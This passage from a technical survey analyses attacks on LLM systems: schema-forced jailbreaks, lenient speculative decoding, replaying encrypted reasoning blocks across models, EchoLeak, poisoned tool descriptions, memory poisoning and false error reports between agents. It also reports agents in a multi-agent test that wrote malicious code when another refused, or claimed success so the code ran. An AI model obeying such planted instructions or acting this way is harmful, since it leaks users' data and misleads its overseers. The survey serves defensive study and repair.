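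The decoder may contribute less to the divided attack's success than these figures suggest. The model has to reassemble a hidden request, as it does with a cipher, and safety training may not cover requests disguised this way. Sending the same divided request without a grammar would show how much the forced format adds.

An experiment on Phi-3.5-MoE, an open model from Microsoft, shows more clearly what the decoder and the policy each contribute. The model refused a plain harmful request with nearly 100 per cent probability. Requiring a reply in JSON, a common format for structured data, cut that probability by about half. When the schema forced the harmful request into the reply, direct refusals disappeared, but other safe continuations remained very likely. Harmful continuations became the most likely only after the researchers added a system prompt. When the schema also forced in harmful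 text from a weaker model, the five most probable continuations were all harmful.

This attack is joint under the replacement test. The ideal model would use the free text to decline, whatever words the schema had put before that text. A decoder that always left room for a refusal and didn't force harmful text into the reply would also stop the attack.

If a schema fixed every word of the output, even the ideal model could produce only that text. The attacker would just get back the text they had supplied, which is harmless unless other software acts on it. If an attacker could change an approval system's schema so that "approve" was the only valid answer, the attack would be system only.

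Training can reduce the attack's success rate without eliminating the risk. On a version of Llama 3 trained with Circuit Breakers, the attack with the request in the schema succeeded on 32 per cent of 50 requests, compared with 84 per cent on the ordinary version. Combining it with a prompt from an automated jailbreaking program raised the success rate on the trained version to 78 per cent, although the prompt alone had succeeded on only 6 per cent.

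Zhang, Zhao and colleagues propose refusal tokens that no grammar can exclude, and software that records which tokens a schema forced. Applications would then have to handle a refusal where they expected output that fits the schema. In early 2025, the researchers told OpenAI, Google and the maintainers of XGrammar, a constrained-decoding program, about the attacks. The XGrammar maintainers acknowledged the problem. The researchers can't see what OpenAI and Google have changed since, and both companies have released newer models than those tested.

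### How speculative decoding works

A large model normally has to run once for every token it produces. Speculative decoding saves time by having a small model draft several tokens, often five, which the large model then checks in a single run. Let p be the large model's probability for a drafted token, and q the small model's. The decoder accepts the token with probability

min(1, p/q)

If the large model rejects the token, it discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement from the tokens to which it gives a higher probability than the small model does. The chance of picking each one is proportional to the difference between the two probabilities.

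This rule reproduces the large model's probabilities exactly. When q is greater than p, the small model drafts the token with probability q and the decoder accepts it with probability p/q, so it appears with probability p. When p is greater than q, the decoder always accepts the drafted token, and the replacements for other, rejected tokens add the missing p − q.

Suppose a token that opens a compliant answer to a harmful request has probability p = 0.02 under the large model and q = 0.5 under the small one. The small model drafts it half the time and the decoder accepts 4 per cent of those drafts, so the token appears 2 per cent of the time, just as it would if the large model worked alone.

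Some systems save more time by accepting more drafts. A rule five times as lenient would accept this token with probability 5p/q, or 20 per cent. The token would then appear 10 per cent of the time, even though the attacker has done nothing new and the large model still gives it a probability of only 2 per cent.

### What lenient decoding costs

In *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six lenient rules. (They use p and q the other way round.) In their main tests, models with 0.6 or 1 billion parameters drafted tokens for models with 8 billion. These tests used 200 jailbreak attempts, 200 prompt injections, 164 programming problems and 200 mathematics problems.

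They scored each rule on a scale where 0 means the system did as badly as the small model and 1 means it did as well as the large one. The table converts their averages back into percentages. The last column shows a repair that uses the exact rule for the first token and a lenient rule after that.

| Test | Models | Large model alone | Exact rule | Lenient rules | With repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
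| Jailbreaks that succeeded | Qwen3 | 10.5% | 9.2% | 25.8% | 6.9% |
| | Llama 3 | 8.5% | 15.9% | 34.3% | 30.9% |
| Injections that succeeded | Qwen3 | 18.0% | 24.7% | 41.7% | 32.7% |
| | Llama 3 | 17.0% | 18.3% | 35.9% | 28.2% |
| Programming problems solved | Qwen3 | 85.4% | 83.0% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| | Llama 3 | 70.1% | 68.3% | 65.0% | 65.5% |
| Mathematics problems solved | Qwen3 | 93.0% | 93.0% | 90.1% | 92.1% |
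| | Llama 3 | 82.0% | 81.0% | 78.5% | 79.1% |

The lenient rules raised attack success by 17 or 18 percentage points over the exact rule in every row, while the share of problems solved fell by only about 3 points. A developer who tested only programming and mathematics could easily miss the loss of security.

The first two columns of results should match in theory, but they differ by up to 7 points, perhaps because of rounding in the computations or inconsistent judging, so small differences elsewhere in the table mean little. The averages also cover six rules and settings from cautious to very lenient. One of the rules, MARS, kept almost all of the large Qwen model's resistance to jailbreaks.

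Much of the lenient rules' extra speed came on the attack prompts. With the Qwen models, the exact rule made mathematics 1.81 times as fast as running the large model alone, and the lenient rules raised this only to 1.82. On jailbreaks, the lenient rules raised the speedup from 1.05 to 1.54. The exact rule is slow on jailbreaks because the two models often disagree, in many cases with the large model refusing and the small one complying.

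Zhang, Wang and colleagues explain the difference between security and usefulness with a limit on how far a lenient rule can change a system's average score:

change in average score ≤ sum over all positions t of (TV_t × I_t)

TV_t measures how far the rule shifts the probabilities of the token at position t. I_t is the largest difference the choice of that token can make to the expected score. In the attack tests, both were largest for the first few tokens, which fits Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training mostly affects how a reply begins. In mathematics and programming, I_t was spread more evenly across positions, since a mistake anywhere can make the answer wrong.

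SecureSD, a repair based on this explanation, applies the exact rule to the first few tokens. Applying it to one token protected the Qwen models from the extra jailbreaks but did little for Llama. Extending it to the first four tokens cut the Llama models' jailbreak rate to about 8 per cent, close to the large model's own rate, with almost no loss of speed.

An attacker who knew about the repair might try to delay the harmful part of the reply until the lenient rule took over. The researchers tested 200 injections of this kind, with the exact rule applied to the first 12 tokens. On the Qwen models, 39.5 per cent succeeded, compared with 58.5 per cent without the repair and 37.5 per cent for the large model alone. A safe opening seems to make the large model more likely to reject unsafe drafts later.

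All the tests used open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Widely used software for running models supports lenient rules, but the tests don't show whether any commercial service uses one lenient enough to matter.

The form of a lenient rule determines whether it makes an attack joint or system-only. In the numerical example, the rule multiplies p, so the extra attacks are joint. An ideal large model would give the harmful continuation a probability of zero, and five times zero is still zero. Restoring the exact rule would also remove the extra 8 percentage points, but the original 2 per cent would remain because it comes from the policy.

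One of the six rules adds a fixed amount to the acceptance probability instead. If that amount were 0.1, a token that the small model drafts half the time would appear in 5 per cent of replies even if the ideal model gave it zero probability. A long harmful answer would remain unlikely, because the decoder would have to accept many such tokens in a row. But if a program needs only a yes or a no, one wrong token is enough, and the attack is system only.

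### Why providers returned sealed reasoning

The conversation that software stores between requests can include the model's reasoning. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hide most of this reasoning from customers, mainly because a competitor could use it to train another model. The reasoning can also contain harmful or private details that the final answer leaves out. But the model may need it again, for example when a tool result comes back.

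The three companies encrypted the reasoning and sent it to the customer's software as a block of unreadable text. The software sent the block back with each later request, and the provider's servers decrypted it for the model. Keeping the reasoning on the provider's own servers would take storage, and some customers choose settings under which the provider keeps none of their data.

The servers could also detect any change to a block, so customers could neither read the reasoning nor edit it. But the servers didn't properly check where a block had come from, so a customer could copy an intact block from one conversation into another.

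In May, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) described this weakness in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*. He found that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted old blocks in new sessions and even in different accounts, and inferred that each company probably used a single key for all customers. In one test, a model reasoned about a social security number. When Green put the sealed block into a session on another account, the model produced the same number without being asked.

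By the replacement test, that leak is system only. The ideal model would also have mistaken the number for part of its own earlier reasoning, because nothing in the context showed that it came from someone else's account.

Green had less success with information that he had told the first model to keep secret, because the second model mostly kept it secret too. He also found a way to extract secrets without moving a block. If a user can make the amount of reasoning depend on a secret, the length of the sealed block and the time the model takes to reply both reveal the secret. Better encryption wouldn't prevent this. The attack is also hard to classify, because a rule against revealing a secret may or may not forbid the model to reason about it.

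Green reported both problems. OpenAI replied that it couldn't reproduce his results, and Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might add a warning to its documentation for developers. Green thought Anthropic's decision was reasonable, but still advised both companies to stop accepting blocks from other sessions and accounts.

### How researchers read the sealed blocks

In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, published in August 2026, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues turned Green's observation into a practical attack. They tested whether blocks would work in other sessions, for other users and in other models from the same company. In July, every Claude model they tested could read the others' blocks, except that Fable 5's blocks worked only in Fable 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could read blocks from earlier generations, and the Gemini models could read one another's.

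The most important technique was moving blocks between models. Training and filters make it hard to get a company's best models to reveal their reasoning, but its cheaper models often have weaker protection. The researchers gave a strong model's block to a cheaper model from the same company and got it to write out the block's contents. They never had to jailbreak the strong model, and the provider would have found nothing unusual when monitoring it.

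Nobody outside the companies could compare the recovered texts with the original reasoning, so the researchers compared the length of each recovered text with the number of reasoning tokens the provider had reported, using 120 programming problems for each model. Luca Beurer-Kellner of Snyk, a security company that contributed to the study, gives the results in a blog post with the same title as the paper. The median ratio was 1.00 for all three companies, and 82 to 89 per cent of the recovered texts were within 5 per cent of the expected length. Matching lengths don't prove that the words were right. The recovered passwords and keys are better evidence, particularly those that appeared nowhere in the readable conversation.

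### Secrets in public logs

Developers often publish records of their agents' work so that others can study or repeat it. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 of these records from GitHub and Hugging Face and decoded 315,320 sealed blocks. They found 182 credentials, such as passwords and the keys that programs use to log in to services, and 367 items of personal data.

These totals appear to include benchmark sessions, some of which give the agent an invented person's passport and payment details. Real users' sessions contained 62 keys for online services, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens, 7 private cryptographic keys and 30 personal email addresses. A language model labelled the items, so some may be mislabelled.

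Only 0.3 per cent of the blocks contained private information, but 4.9 per cent of the records had at least one such block. Of the 704 sensitive items from real users, 640 also appeared in the readable part of the record. The other 64 appeared only in the sealed reasoning. Some may have come from the agent's memory, and users may have deleted others from the readable text before publishing the records.

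When a user asked an agent to remove secrets from a session, the model sometimes listed the passwords and keys in its reasoning. The user then published a record that looked clean but still contained the list, sealed in the model's reasoning.

Sealed reasoning can also contain harmful material that a filter on the final answer would miss. In one demonstration, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8 to think about why some cars are easy to steal but to answer only with advice for manufacturers. The answer was harmless, but the decoded reasoning described weaknesses that thieves exploit.

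Getting a cheaper model to reveal another model's reasoning exploits both the model and the server. An ideal model would follow its developer's rule against disclosing hidden reasoning. Servers could also stop the attack, without any change to the models, by rejecting reasoning blocks from other models and conversations.

### Instructions hidden in sealed reasoning

An attacker could also use a sealed block to give a model instructions. The attacker gets a model to adopt a malicious instruction in its reasoning, then puts the resulting block into a shared record of an agent's work. When a victim continues the work from that record, they send the block to the provider, and the model reads the instruction as part of its own earlier thinking. Neither the victim nor a monitor that checks only the visible conversation can read the block.

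Panfilov and colleagues demonstrated this by moving a block from OpenAI's o4-mini into a session with GPT-5.6 Sol. When the user asked for a script to edit a presentation, the model wrote one that also uploaded the presentation to an attacker's server. The researchers also put a block from Claude Haiku 4.5 near the end of a long research task. When Claude Opus 4.7 continued the task, it kept a log of its methods and uploaded the log after every change. The paper gives no success rates for these tests, so they show only that the attack can work.

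Ye and colleagues' forged reasoning was plain text that imitated a model's style, so a model that relied on role labels could have rejected it. In this attack, the label is correct in a narrow sense because a model from the same company did write the reasoning, but the servers wrongly accept it as part of the current conversation. The ideal model cannot detect that error, so the attack is system only.

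A model might detect that its reasoning mentions an instruction that is missing from the visible conversation. But software often shortens long conversations, so the user could have given the instruction in a part that was removed. Treating all such reasoning as unreliable would make it much less useful for continuing a task.

### Fixes and proposed repairs

Before publishing, Panfilov and colleagues reported their findings to the three providers, as well as to Microsoft and Hugging Face. All the providers acknowledged the report, and the attacks then stopped working for the researchers. Beurer-Kellner's post attributes this largely to stricter checks, such as tying each block to the conversation and model that produced it. The companies in effect ran the reverse test by repairing the component, although they may also have changed other defences.

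The paper proposes several repairs, each with its own costs:

| Repair | What it prevents | What it costs or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Keep reasoning on the provider's servers and give customers only a reference number | Customers have no sealed text to copy | More storage and more complicated software |
| Tie each block to a user account | Reading blocks from other people's records | Users can still decode their own blocks |
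| Tie each block to its conversation and the block before it | Moving a single block into a new conversation | An attacker can replay the whole conversation |
| Reject blocks made for a different model | Using a cheaper model to read a stronger one's reasoning | Customers can't easily switch models during a task |
| Retire the old encryption keys | Decoding blocks that are already public | Customers can't continue old saved sessions |

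The third repair would give each block a tag computed from the one before it:

tag for block n + 1 = H(user ‖ session ‖ H(block n ‖ salt₂) ‖ salt₁)

H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes if the text does. The sign ‖ joins pieces of text, and the salts are extra values mixed into the calculation. A block would fail the check if it were moved to another account or session, or placed after the wrong block.

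Ordinary use breaks a simple chain, because customers split a conversation into two branches and software drops old messages to save space. The researchers therefore suggest a tree of hashes, which would let the server check the order of the remaining blocks after software had removed some.

They also suggest that servers should never accept the same block twice. That conflicts with the existing design, in which the customer's software sends earlier blocks back with each request. The server would also have to remember which blocks it had seen, although the blocks were given to customers so that it wouldn't have to store anything.

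Anyone who published a record with sealed blocks should treat the secrets in it as exposed and replace any passwords and keys, since somebody may have decoded the blocks before the fixes. Beurer-Kellner advises removing the blocks before sharing a record, because users can't inspect them for secrets.

Encryption can't hide reasoning from the model that has to read it. A user who gets the model to reveal its reasoning within the original conversation doesn't need to move an encrypted block to another conversation. Defending against this attack depends entirely on the model's training and filters.

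## Attacks through tools, memory and links between agents

An agent takes in text from search programs, tools, stored memories and other agents. Its output goes to browsers, mail servers and sometimes further agents. Each connection relies on an assumption about trust, for example that the author of a tool's description is honest. If the assumption is wrong, an attacker may be able to get data or trigger actions that they couldn't through the model alone.

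### Retrieval and output: EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. In January 2025, the company Aim Security found that an outsider could steal some of this material by sending a single email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes the attack, catalogued as CVE-2025-32711. "Zero-click" means that the victim didn't have to click on anything, though they did have to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. To make this likely, the researchers wrote a long email with sections on many ordinary workplace topics.

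The table follows the data out of the organisation.

| Step | What should have stopped it | Needed a misled model? |
|---|---|---|
| The email gets past a classifier that looks for injections | The classifier, which missed instructions worded as if for a human reader | No |
| Copilot's search program puts the email in the context beside internal documents | A rule separating outsiders' emails from internal data | No |
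| Copilot writes sensitive information into the web address of an image | The model's respect for authority | Yes |
| The address stays in Copilot's reply | A filter, which removed links written in the usual format but missed another format | No |
| The user's browser tries to load the image | A list of sites from which the page may load images | No |
| A Microsoft Teams service on that list passes the request to the attacker's server | A check on which outside addresses the service may fetch | No |

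The model also had to leave the email out of its list of sources, but this only hid the theft.

Two assumptions about trust failed: that any text in an employee's mailbox could safely go into the same context as confidential files, and that a request to a Microsoft address would stay within Microsoft.

EchoLeak is joint under the replacement test. If the software labelled the email as retrieved data, the ideal model would not have followed the instructions in it. Repairing the reply filter would also have stopped the attack. Repairing only the Teams service would have left two weaker versions of the attack. In one, the user had to click a link. The other went through SharePoint and needed the user to accept an invitation.

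Ravia calls the model's mistake an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text gets the model to use trusted data from elsewhere in its context. He compares the email to a program with few privileges that gets a more privileged program to act for it, much as Hardy's compiler user did. The term could be useful to defenders, because software that tracks where text came from might stop an outsider's email from determining what happens to internal files, even if it doesn't recognise the email as an attack.

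Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before Aim published it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) calls it the first known case of a prompt injection being used to steal data from a production system, although researchers had only shown that such a theft was possible. Willison (2025) considered it an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products, all of which combined private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out.

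According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft has since begun removing embedded images and the overlooked link format from outside content. It has also reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside messages in some contexts, although Copilot may then miss useful information.

Browser controls can't stop every leak of this kind. In ShadowLeak, a related attack, a hidden instruction in an email got ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to find private information in a Gmail account and visit a web address containing that information. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might have no record of it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. ShadowLeak is also a joint attack, because it needed both a misled model and an agent that could send private data to any address.

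### Descriptions on a tool server

Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets software from different companies work together. A tool provider runs a server, which sends the agent's software a list giving each tool's name, the inputs it accepts and a description in ordinary language. The software copies these descriptions into the model's context to explain what the tools do, so the model processes even the descriptions of tools it never uses.

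Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) showed how an attacker could use a tool's description to steal secrets from a user of Cursor, a coding agent. The researchers made a tool that appeared only to add two numbers. Its description also told the model to read a private key and a file of login details, and to pass their contents to the tool in an extra input field. When the user asked Cursor to add two numbers, it sent the secrets to the tool's server. Cursor asked the user to approve the call first, but the approval window didn't show the full input, so the user couldn't see the key.

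In another demonstration, Cursor had an email tool from a trusted server and an addition tool from a malicious one. The attacker had written in the addition tool's description that all email had to go to a different address for technical reasons. Cursor then sent the user's emails to the attacker, even when the user named another recipient. Cursor never had to call the malicious tool, so a list of the tools it used would have looked normal.

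Software often treats a tool description as trusted documentation, but anyone who runs a tool server can write one and change it later. In what Invariant Labs calls a "rug pull", the user approves a harmless tool and the server then sends a new description.

The result of the replacement test depends on the tool description's role label. In the email assistant described earlier, tool descriptions are part of the system prompt and have more authority than the user, so the ideal model would obey a malicious description. The diversion would stop if the email tool were repaired to send messages only to recipients the user had chosen. With this layout, the attack is therefore system only.

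Giving tool descriptions a less trusted label would protect the ideal model but could make tools harder to use, because a description needs some authority over how the model calls the tool it describes. It should have none over other tools, but the usual role labels can't express that limit. Real models might ignore the limit anyway, since Ye and colleagues found that they rely heavily on style.

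Invariant Labs recommends three repairs:

- Showing users the whole description would let them spot suspicious instructions, if they read it.
- Pinning the description, by storing a short code computed from its text, would reveal later changes. It wouldn't help if the description was malicious from the start.
- Restricting the flow of data between servers could stop a tool receiving information it doesn't need.

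The company sells software for the last of these. Its demonstrations show that the attack can work, but not how often.

An attack can also succeed because a tool accepts whatever the agent sends it without checking it. *From Recon to Free Flights* (Amit, 2026), a post by the security company Akamai, describes an invented travel-booking agent that may book a flight only after a successful payment appears in the conversation. An attacker adds a false payment record to the conversation, and the agent books the flight.

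If the false record is in the user's message, the attack is joint, because the ideal model can see that the user wrote it. If the application lets customers send in an edited conversation history, the record could carry the payment tool's label and deceive even the ideal model, which makes the attack system only. In both cases, the booking tool should look up the payment in the company's own database.

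### How one planted memory affects later sessions

In some products, the model saves memories for later conversations by calling a tool. In others, a separate program reads the conversation and selects what to keep. Either way, the software treats the saved entry as reflecting something the user said or wanted.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested attackers who control only a document that the user gives to the assistant. The attacker wants the assistant to save a false memory, for example that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain site. They can't see or edit the memory store, and they aren't present in later conversations. The attack succeeds if the system saves the memory, retrieves it later and acts on it:

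P(attack works) = P(saved) × P(retrieved, if saved) × P(used, if retrieved)

Suppose an attacker plants one document, and the probability is 0.9 that the system saves its instructions to memory, 0.8 that a later conversation retrieves them, and 0.7 that the model then follows them. The attack has about a 50 per cent chance of working in one later conversation, but a saved memory can be retrieved in every conversation to which it might be relevant. Over five such conversations, the chance that the attack works at least once is 0.9 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)⁵], or nearly 89 per cent, if retrieval and use are independent each time.

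Pulipaka and colleagues used 700 pairs, each made up of a document and a false memory. The documents included news articles, legal filings and code. The false memory was meant to change what the assistant said in 500 pairs and what actions it took in the other 200. The researchers used language models to develop attack wording that could work with many documents and memories.

GPT-5.5 saved up to 99.8 per cent of the false memories, and Kimi K2.6 saved 95 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 15 of the 200 that were meant to affect actions. This large difference suggests that training can greatly reduce how often models save false memories.

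The researchers also tested the attack in later conversations, when the original document was no longer in the context. In tests that combined all three stages and used a separate program to retrieve memories, the attack changed the assistant's conversation as intended in 41.0 to 73.9 per cent of cases. It caused the intended action in up to 66 per cent of tasks related to the false memory. These combined figures are more useful than the paper's headline range of 60 to 89 per cent, because the paper defines that range inconsistently. In the abstract it is the share of retrieved memories that led to harmful actions, but in the introduction it is the share of memories that were retrieved.

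These tests don't follow a planted memory as the agent keeps working and saving new memories. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that does, using 155 sequences of up to 60 task sessions in office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. They added malicious text to one tool result in each sequence, then let the agent continue without further interference.

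A bad entry in an agent's memory can persist, meaning the system retrieves the original entry, and it can also propagate, meaning its text spreads to new or rewritten entries. Suppose an email plants a false preference for sending copies of invoices to an outsider. If the agent follows it, the memory system may save a record of the agent doing so. Deleting the original entry would then leave that record, which looks like the user's normal practice.

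Yang and colleagues found that all five memory systems they tested were vulnerable, though to very different degrees. Adapting the attack's wording to each system raised its success rate by about 2 to 31 per cent. They report both the share of task sequences in which the attack worked at least once and the share of later tasks it affected. These measures can differ greatly. An attack that worked once in every sequence of 20 later tasks would score 100 per cent on the first and 5 per cent on the second.

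The way a system stores information also affects how easily its memory can be corrupted. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents and found corruption rates of 55 to 67 per cent without a defence. Systems that stored whole passages were the most vulnerable, while those that split text into separate facts were more resistant. Text from tools and other agents corrupted memories more often than text from users.

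Some high success rates come from artificial conditions. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) makes this criticism of an earlier attack that reportedly put false entries into memory more than 95 per cent of the time. Pulipaka and colleagues also chose their own documents and later tasks, so their rates don't predict how often real users would be harmed.

A document can tell a system to save a false preference about the user. If the model saves its own memories, the attack is joint, because the ideal model wouldn't follow the document's instruction, and software that asked the user before saving could also prevent the attack. If a separate program saves memories, the attack can be system only, because that program might store the false preference even though the ideal model correctly ignored the instruction.

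Text saved to memory may also return under a different label. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) describes an agent called Hermes, which loads its saved memories into the system prompt at the start of each session. A sentence saved from a stranger's document can therefore return with more authority than the user's messages. The ideal model would obey that sentence, as it would obey the replayed reasoning in the previous section.

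One defence against false memories is to save the source of each memory and give the entry no more authority than that source had. Asking the user to approve new memories would add another check, though people may approve them without reading carefully. Pulipaka and colleagues found that some defences reduced the number of false memories saved, but that their effectiveness varied across models and they could fail against adaptive attacks.

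### False reports between agents

Developers sometimes divide a task among several agents. One agent, the orchestrator, might assign a second to read a file and a third to run code, then use their reports to choose the next step. The orchestrator treats each report as an accurate account of what happened.

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) showed how attackers can use outside text to exploit this. In the simplest attack, a user asks to see a file. The file contains a fake error message saying that the file can't be read unless someone runs it as a program. The file-reading agent reports this as a real error. The orchestrator then asks the code-running agent to run the file, which gives the attacker control of the computer.

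The researchers call this control-flow hijacking, because the attacker changes which agent acts next. They tested it on three systems for building teams of agents (AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT), using GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two versions of Gemini 1.5. The table compares the results of an attack that began on a web page with those of older injection prompts and of a user's direct requests for the harmful action.

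| System | False error | Older injections | Direct request |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One orchestrator | 58% | 0% | 26% |
| AutoGen, Selector orchestrator | 64% | Not reported | 1% |
| AutoGen, agents in a fixed order | 58% | 1% | 6% |
| CrewAI | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| MetaGPT | 45% | 0% | 50% |

These are the paper's averages. Simple averages of the paper's results for each model are higher for four of the five systems, with the highest at about 77 per cent, so the published averages may weight the runs differently.

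GPT-4o never carried out the direct request, but the false error worked on systems using the model in 58 to 90 per cent of runs. Refusals by individual agents did not always stop the attack. In one run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the file-reading agent wrote some and a third agent ran it. In other runs, the coding agent recognised the danger and added warnings to the code, but reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered it to run the code.

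Triedman and colleagues used three existing templates for the older injections. Nasr and colleagues later found that such fixed attacks can fail on models that adaptive attacks defeat, so the comparison doesn't show that the agents were nearly immune to prompt injection. Triedman's study also didn't test a single agent with the same false error, so it doesn't show how much the links between agents contributed to the attack's success. The models it tested are now several generations old.

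The replacement test is hard to apply because the planted text combines a false error message with a command. The ideal model would ignore a command in a file. But if the software gives the file's contents and genuine error messages the same tool label, the ideal model can't tell them apart, and it might believe the false error and run the file to complete the user's task. The attack is therefore joint if it depends on the command, and system-only if the false error is enough by itself.

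A better file-reading tool would report errors separately from a file's contents, and each agent would keep the two separate when passing them to the next. The system could also ask the user before running an unknown file. Triedman and colleagues tested no defences.

These false reports are an example of what Schwarz calls trust inheritance, in which one stage relies on another's unchecked output. Trust inheritance can also happen without a second agent, such as when a program reads the words in an image and passes them to the model as if they were a user's message. Even the ideal model would obey a command in those words, as it would in any text pasted under the user's label, so the attack would be system only.

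Schwarz lists 41 failure patterns, based on tests in August and September 2025 of models without connected tools. He proposes recording the source of each piece of text, treating decoded text as untrusted, and checking again before the system adopts a plan, calls a tool or saves a memory. He has not yet tested the full design.

Trust can also fail between agents from different companies. In August 2026, Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* reported on tests of OpenAI's Atlas browser by the security company Zenity. Atlas put a tablet in the shopping cart of a signed-in Amazon account, but OpenAI's safeguards stopped it from buying the tablet. The researchers then had Atlas ask Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to complete the order, and Rufus did. They didn't need to mislead Rufus, because the request came from the customer's account, and an ideal model in Rufus would probably have done the same.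 Requiring the customer to confirm the purchase would prevent this, whichever agent made the request, so on Amazon's side the failure is system only.

### A warning that came too late

A safeguard can detect an attack and still fail if it acts after the damage is done. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reported a case in October 2026 involving Manus, an agent that can read a user's Gmail and run code on a server. Researchers at Salt Labs first sent it an email with a hidden instruction. Manus warned the user that the instruction was malicious.

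The researchers then hid a simple piece of JavaScript code in an unusual encoding. Manus appears to have tried to decode the email to display its contents, but its decoding method ran the code. The user saw the warning only after the code had run. The code in the test was harmless, but a criminal could have written harmful code.

The design assumed that a security check would happen before anything in the email could run. Moving the existing check earlier might not have solved the problem, because a check of the encoded text alone might have missed the danger. It would be safer to decode the text without running it, check the result, and only then allow any action. Isolating the decoder from the user's accounts would limit the damage if the check failed.

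If Manus was only trying to read the email, the attack is system only, because the ideal model could have chosen the same decoding method for the same reason, as with the encoded download that Claude Code fetched. If Manus ran the code because the email told it to, the attack is joint, because the ideal model would have refused. Salt Labs' account of the final test fits the first explanation better. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme and says it has been fixed, but TechRadar doesn't describe the repair.

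An earlier flaw in Manus also involved a missing check. Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* describes how planted text got Manus to open its internal coding server to the internet and send the attacker the address and password. This attack was joint because it needed both a misled model and a tool that opened the server without asking the user for approval.

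### Adding connections to the email assistant

Suppose the email assistant could at first only read messages and answer questions, and its maker then added the other parts one at a time. The table shows a new way each addition could lead to harm.

| Part added | New path to harm | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | A stranger's email makes the assistant leave a deadline out of its answer | Policy only |
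| A tool for sending email | A stranger's email makes the assistant forward private messages | Policy only, or joint if approval before sending is considered essential |
| A calendar tool from another company | The tool's description diverts outgoing emails | System only, if the description is in the system prompt |
| Memory | An email read in March creates a false preference that diverts invoices in June | Joint if the model saves memories, system only if another program does |
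| A second agent that pays bills | A stranger's false claim reaches the second agent as the assistant's own report | System only, if the report doesn't identify the source |

A modern model may resist the simplest of these attacks very well. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public challenge to email an assistant based on Claude Opus 4.6 and get it to reveal a file of secrets. None of the more than 6,000 emails succeeded. If these had been independent attempts with the same chance of success, the result would be consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.05 per cent.

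But the assistant had instructions not to reply, so most attackers got no feedback to help them improve their emails. It also began treating emails as suspect when it read several obvious attacks together, so Irarrázaval had to start processing each email in a fresh context. The experiment tested whether emails could extract a secret, not whether a tool description or a false memory could divert the assistant from its ordinary work.

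After about 500 emails, the assistant saved a memory noting that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. The conclusion was sensible and harmless, but it shows that strangers' emails can affect what an assistant remembers even when nobody asks it to save a false preference.

Memory also makes an attack harder to remove. If the calendar tool's description has led the assistant to save a false rule about where to send invoices, disconnecting the tool won't delete that rule. The description may no longer be available when the user investigates why invoices are going to the wrong place.

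The second agent gives an attacker powers that the email assistant doesn't have. The assistant can't pay anyone, but it can report to the payments agent that a supplier has changed its bank details. If the payments agent treats this report as verified, a stranger who can only send an email may be able to redirect a payment. The payments agent should check the new details against a trusted supplier record or ask a person to confirm them through a known phone number. If the payments agent has its own memory, the false details may remain there after the user has deleted the email and corrected the first assistant's memory.

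## What defences can guarantee

The payments agent could avoid that fraud by paying suppliers only with the bank details in a trusted record. A programmer can write this rule, and it works whatever a stranger writes in an email. Training the model to distrust such emails would make the fraud rarer, but nobody could guarantee that it would never succeed. David C draws the same contrast between ordinary confused deputies and language models.

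Put more broadly, the claim is that developers can fix architectural flaws but can only make policy flaws rarer. It depends on three premises:

- Developers can write down the rules that software should follow and check that it follows them.
- Nobody can check a model's learned behaviour on every input.
- An attack does harm only through an action that software can block.

### Can developers specify and check the rules?

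Some rules are easy to specify. Claude for Chrome should act only on clicks made by a person, and one line of code can enforce that. But software can follow a rule exactly and still let an attack through, if the programmer misjudged what the rule permits. Willison (2026), in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, describes several examples:

- Snowflake's Cortex agent could run one file-reading command without approval, because the command seemed harmless. Attackers found a way to put other commands inside it.
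- Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact only a short list of websites. Anthropic's own site was on the list, so an attacker could have the agent upload a user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account.
- The email program Superhuman loaded images only from approved addresses. One of them also hosted Google Forms, which stores whatever anyone sends it, so a planted command could send private emails there.

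Developers can close holes like these completely once they know about them, but they can't be sure that no others remain. Even a known policy flaw, however, may have no complete fix. Håkon Måløy found that hidden instructions in a document could make Microsoft's Copilot for Word alter a new document and copy the instructions into it, so they spread from file to file. Microsoft had 144 days to fix the problem before he published his findings, and Willison reports that no mitigation covers the whole class of attack.

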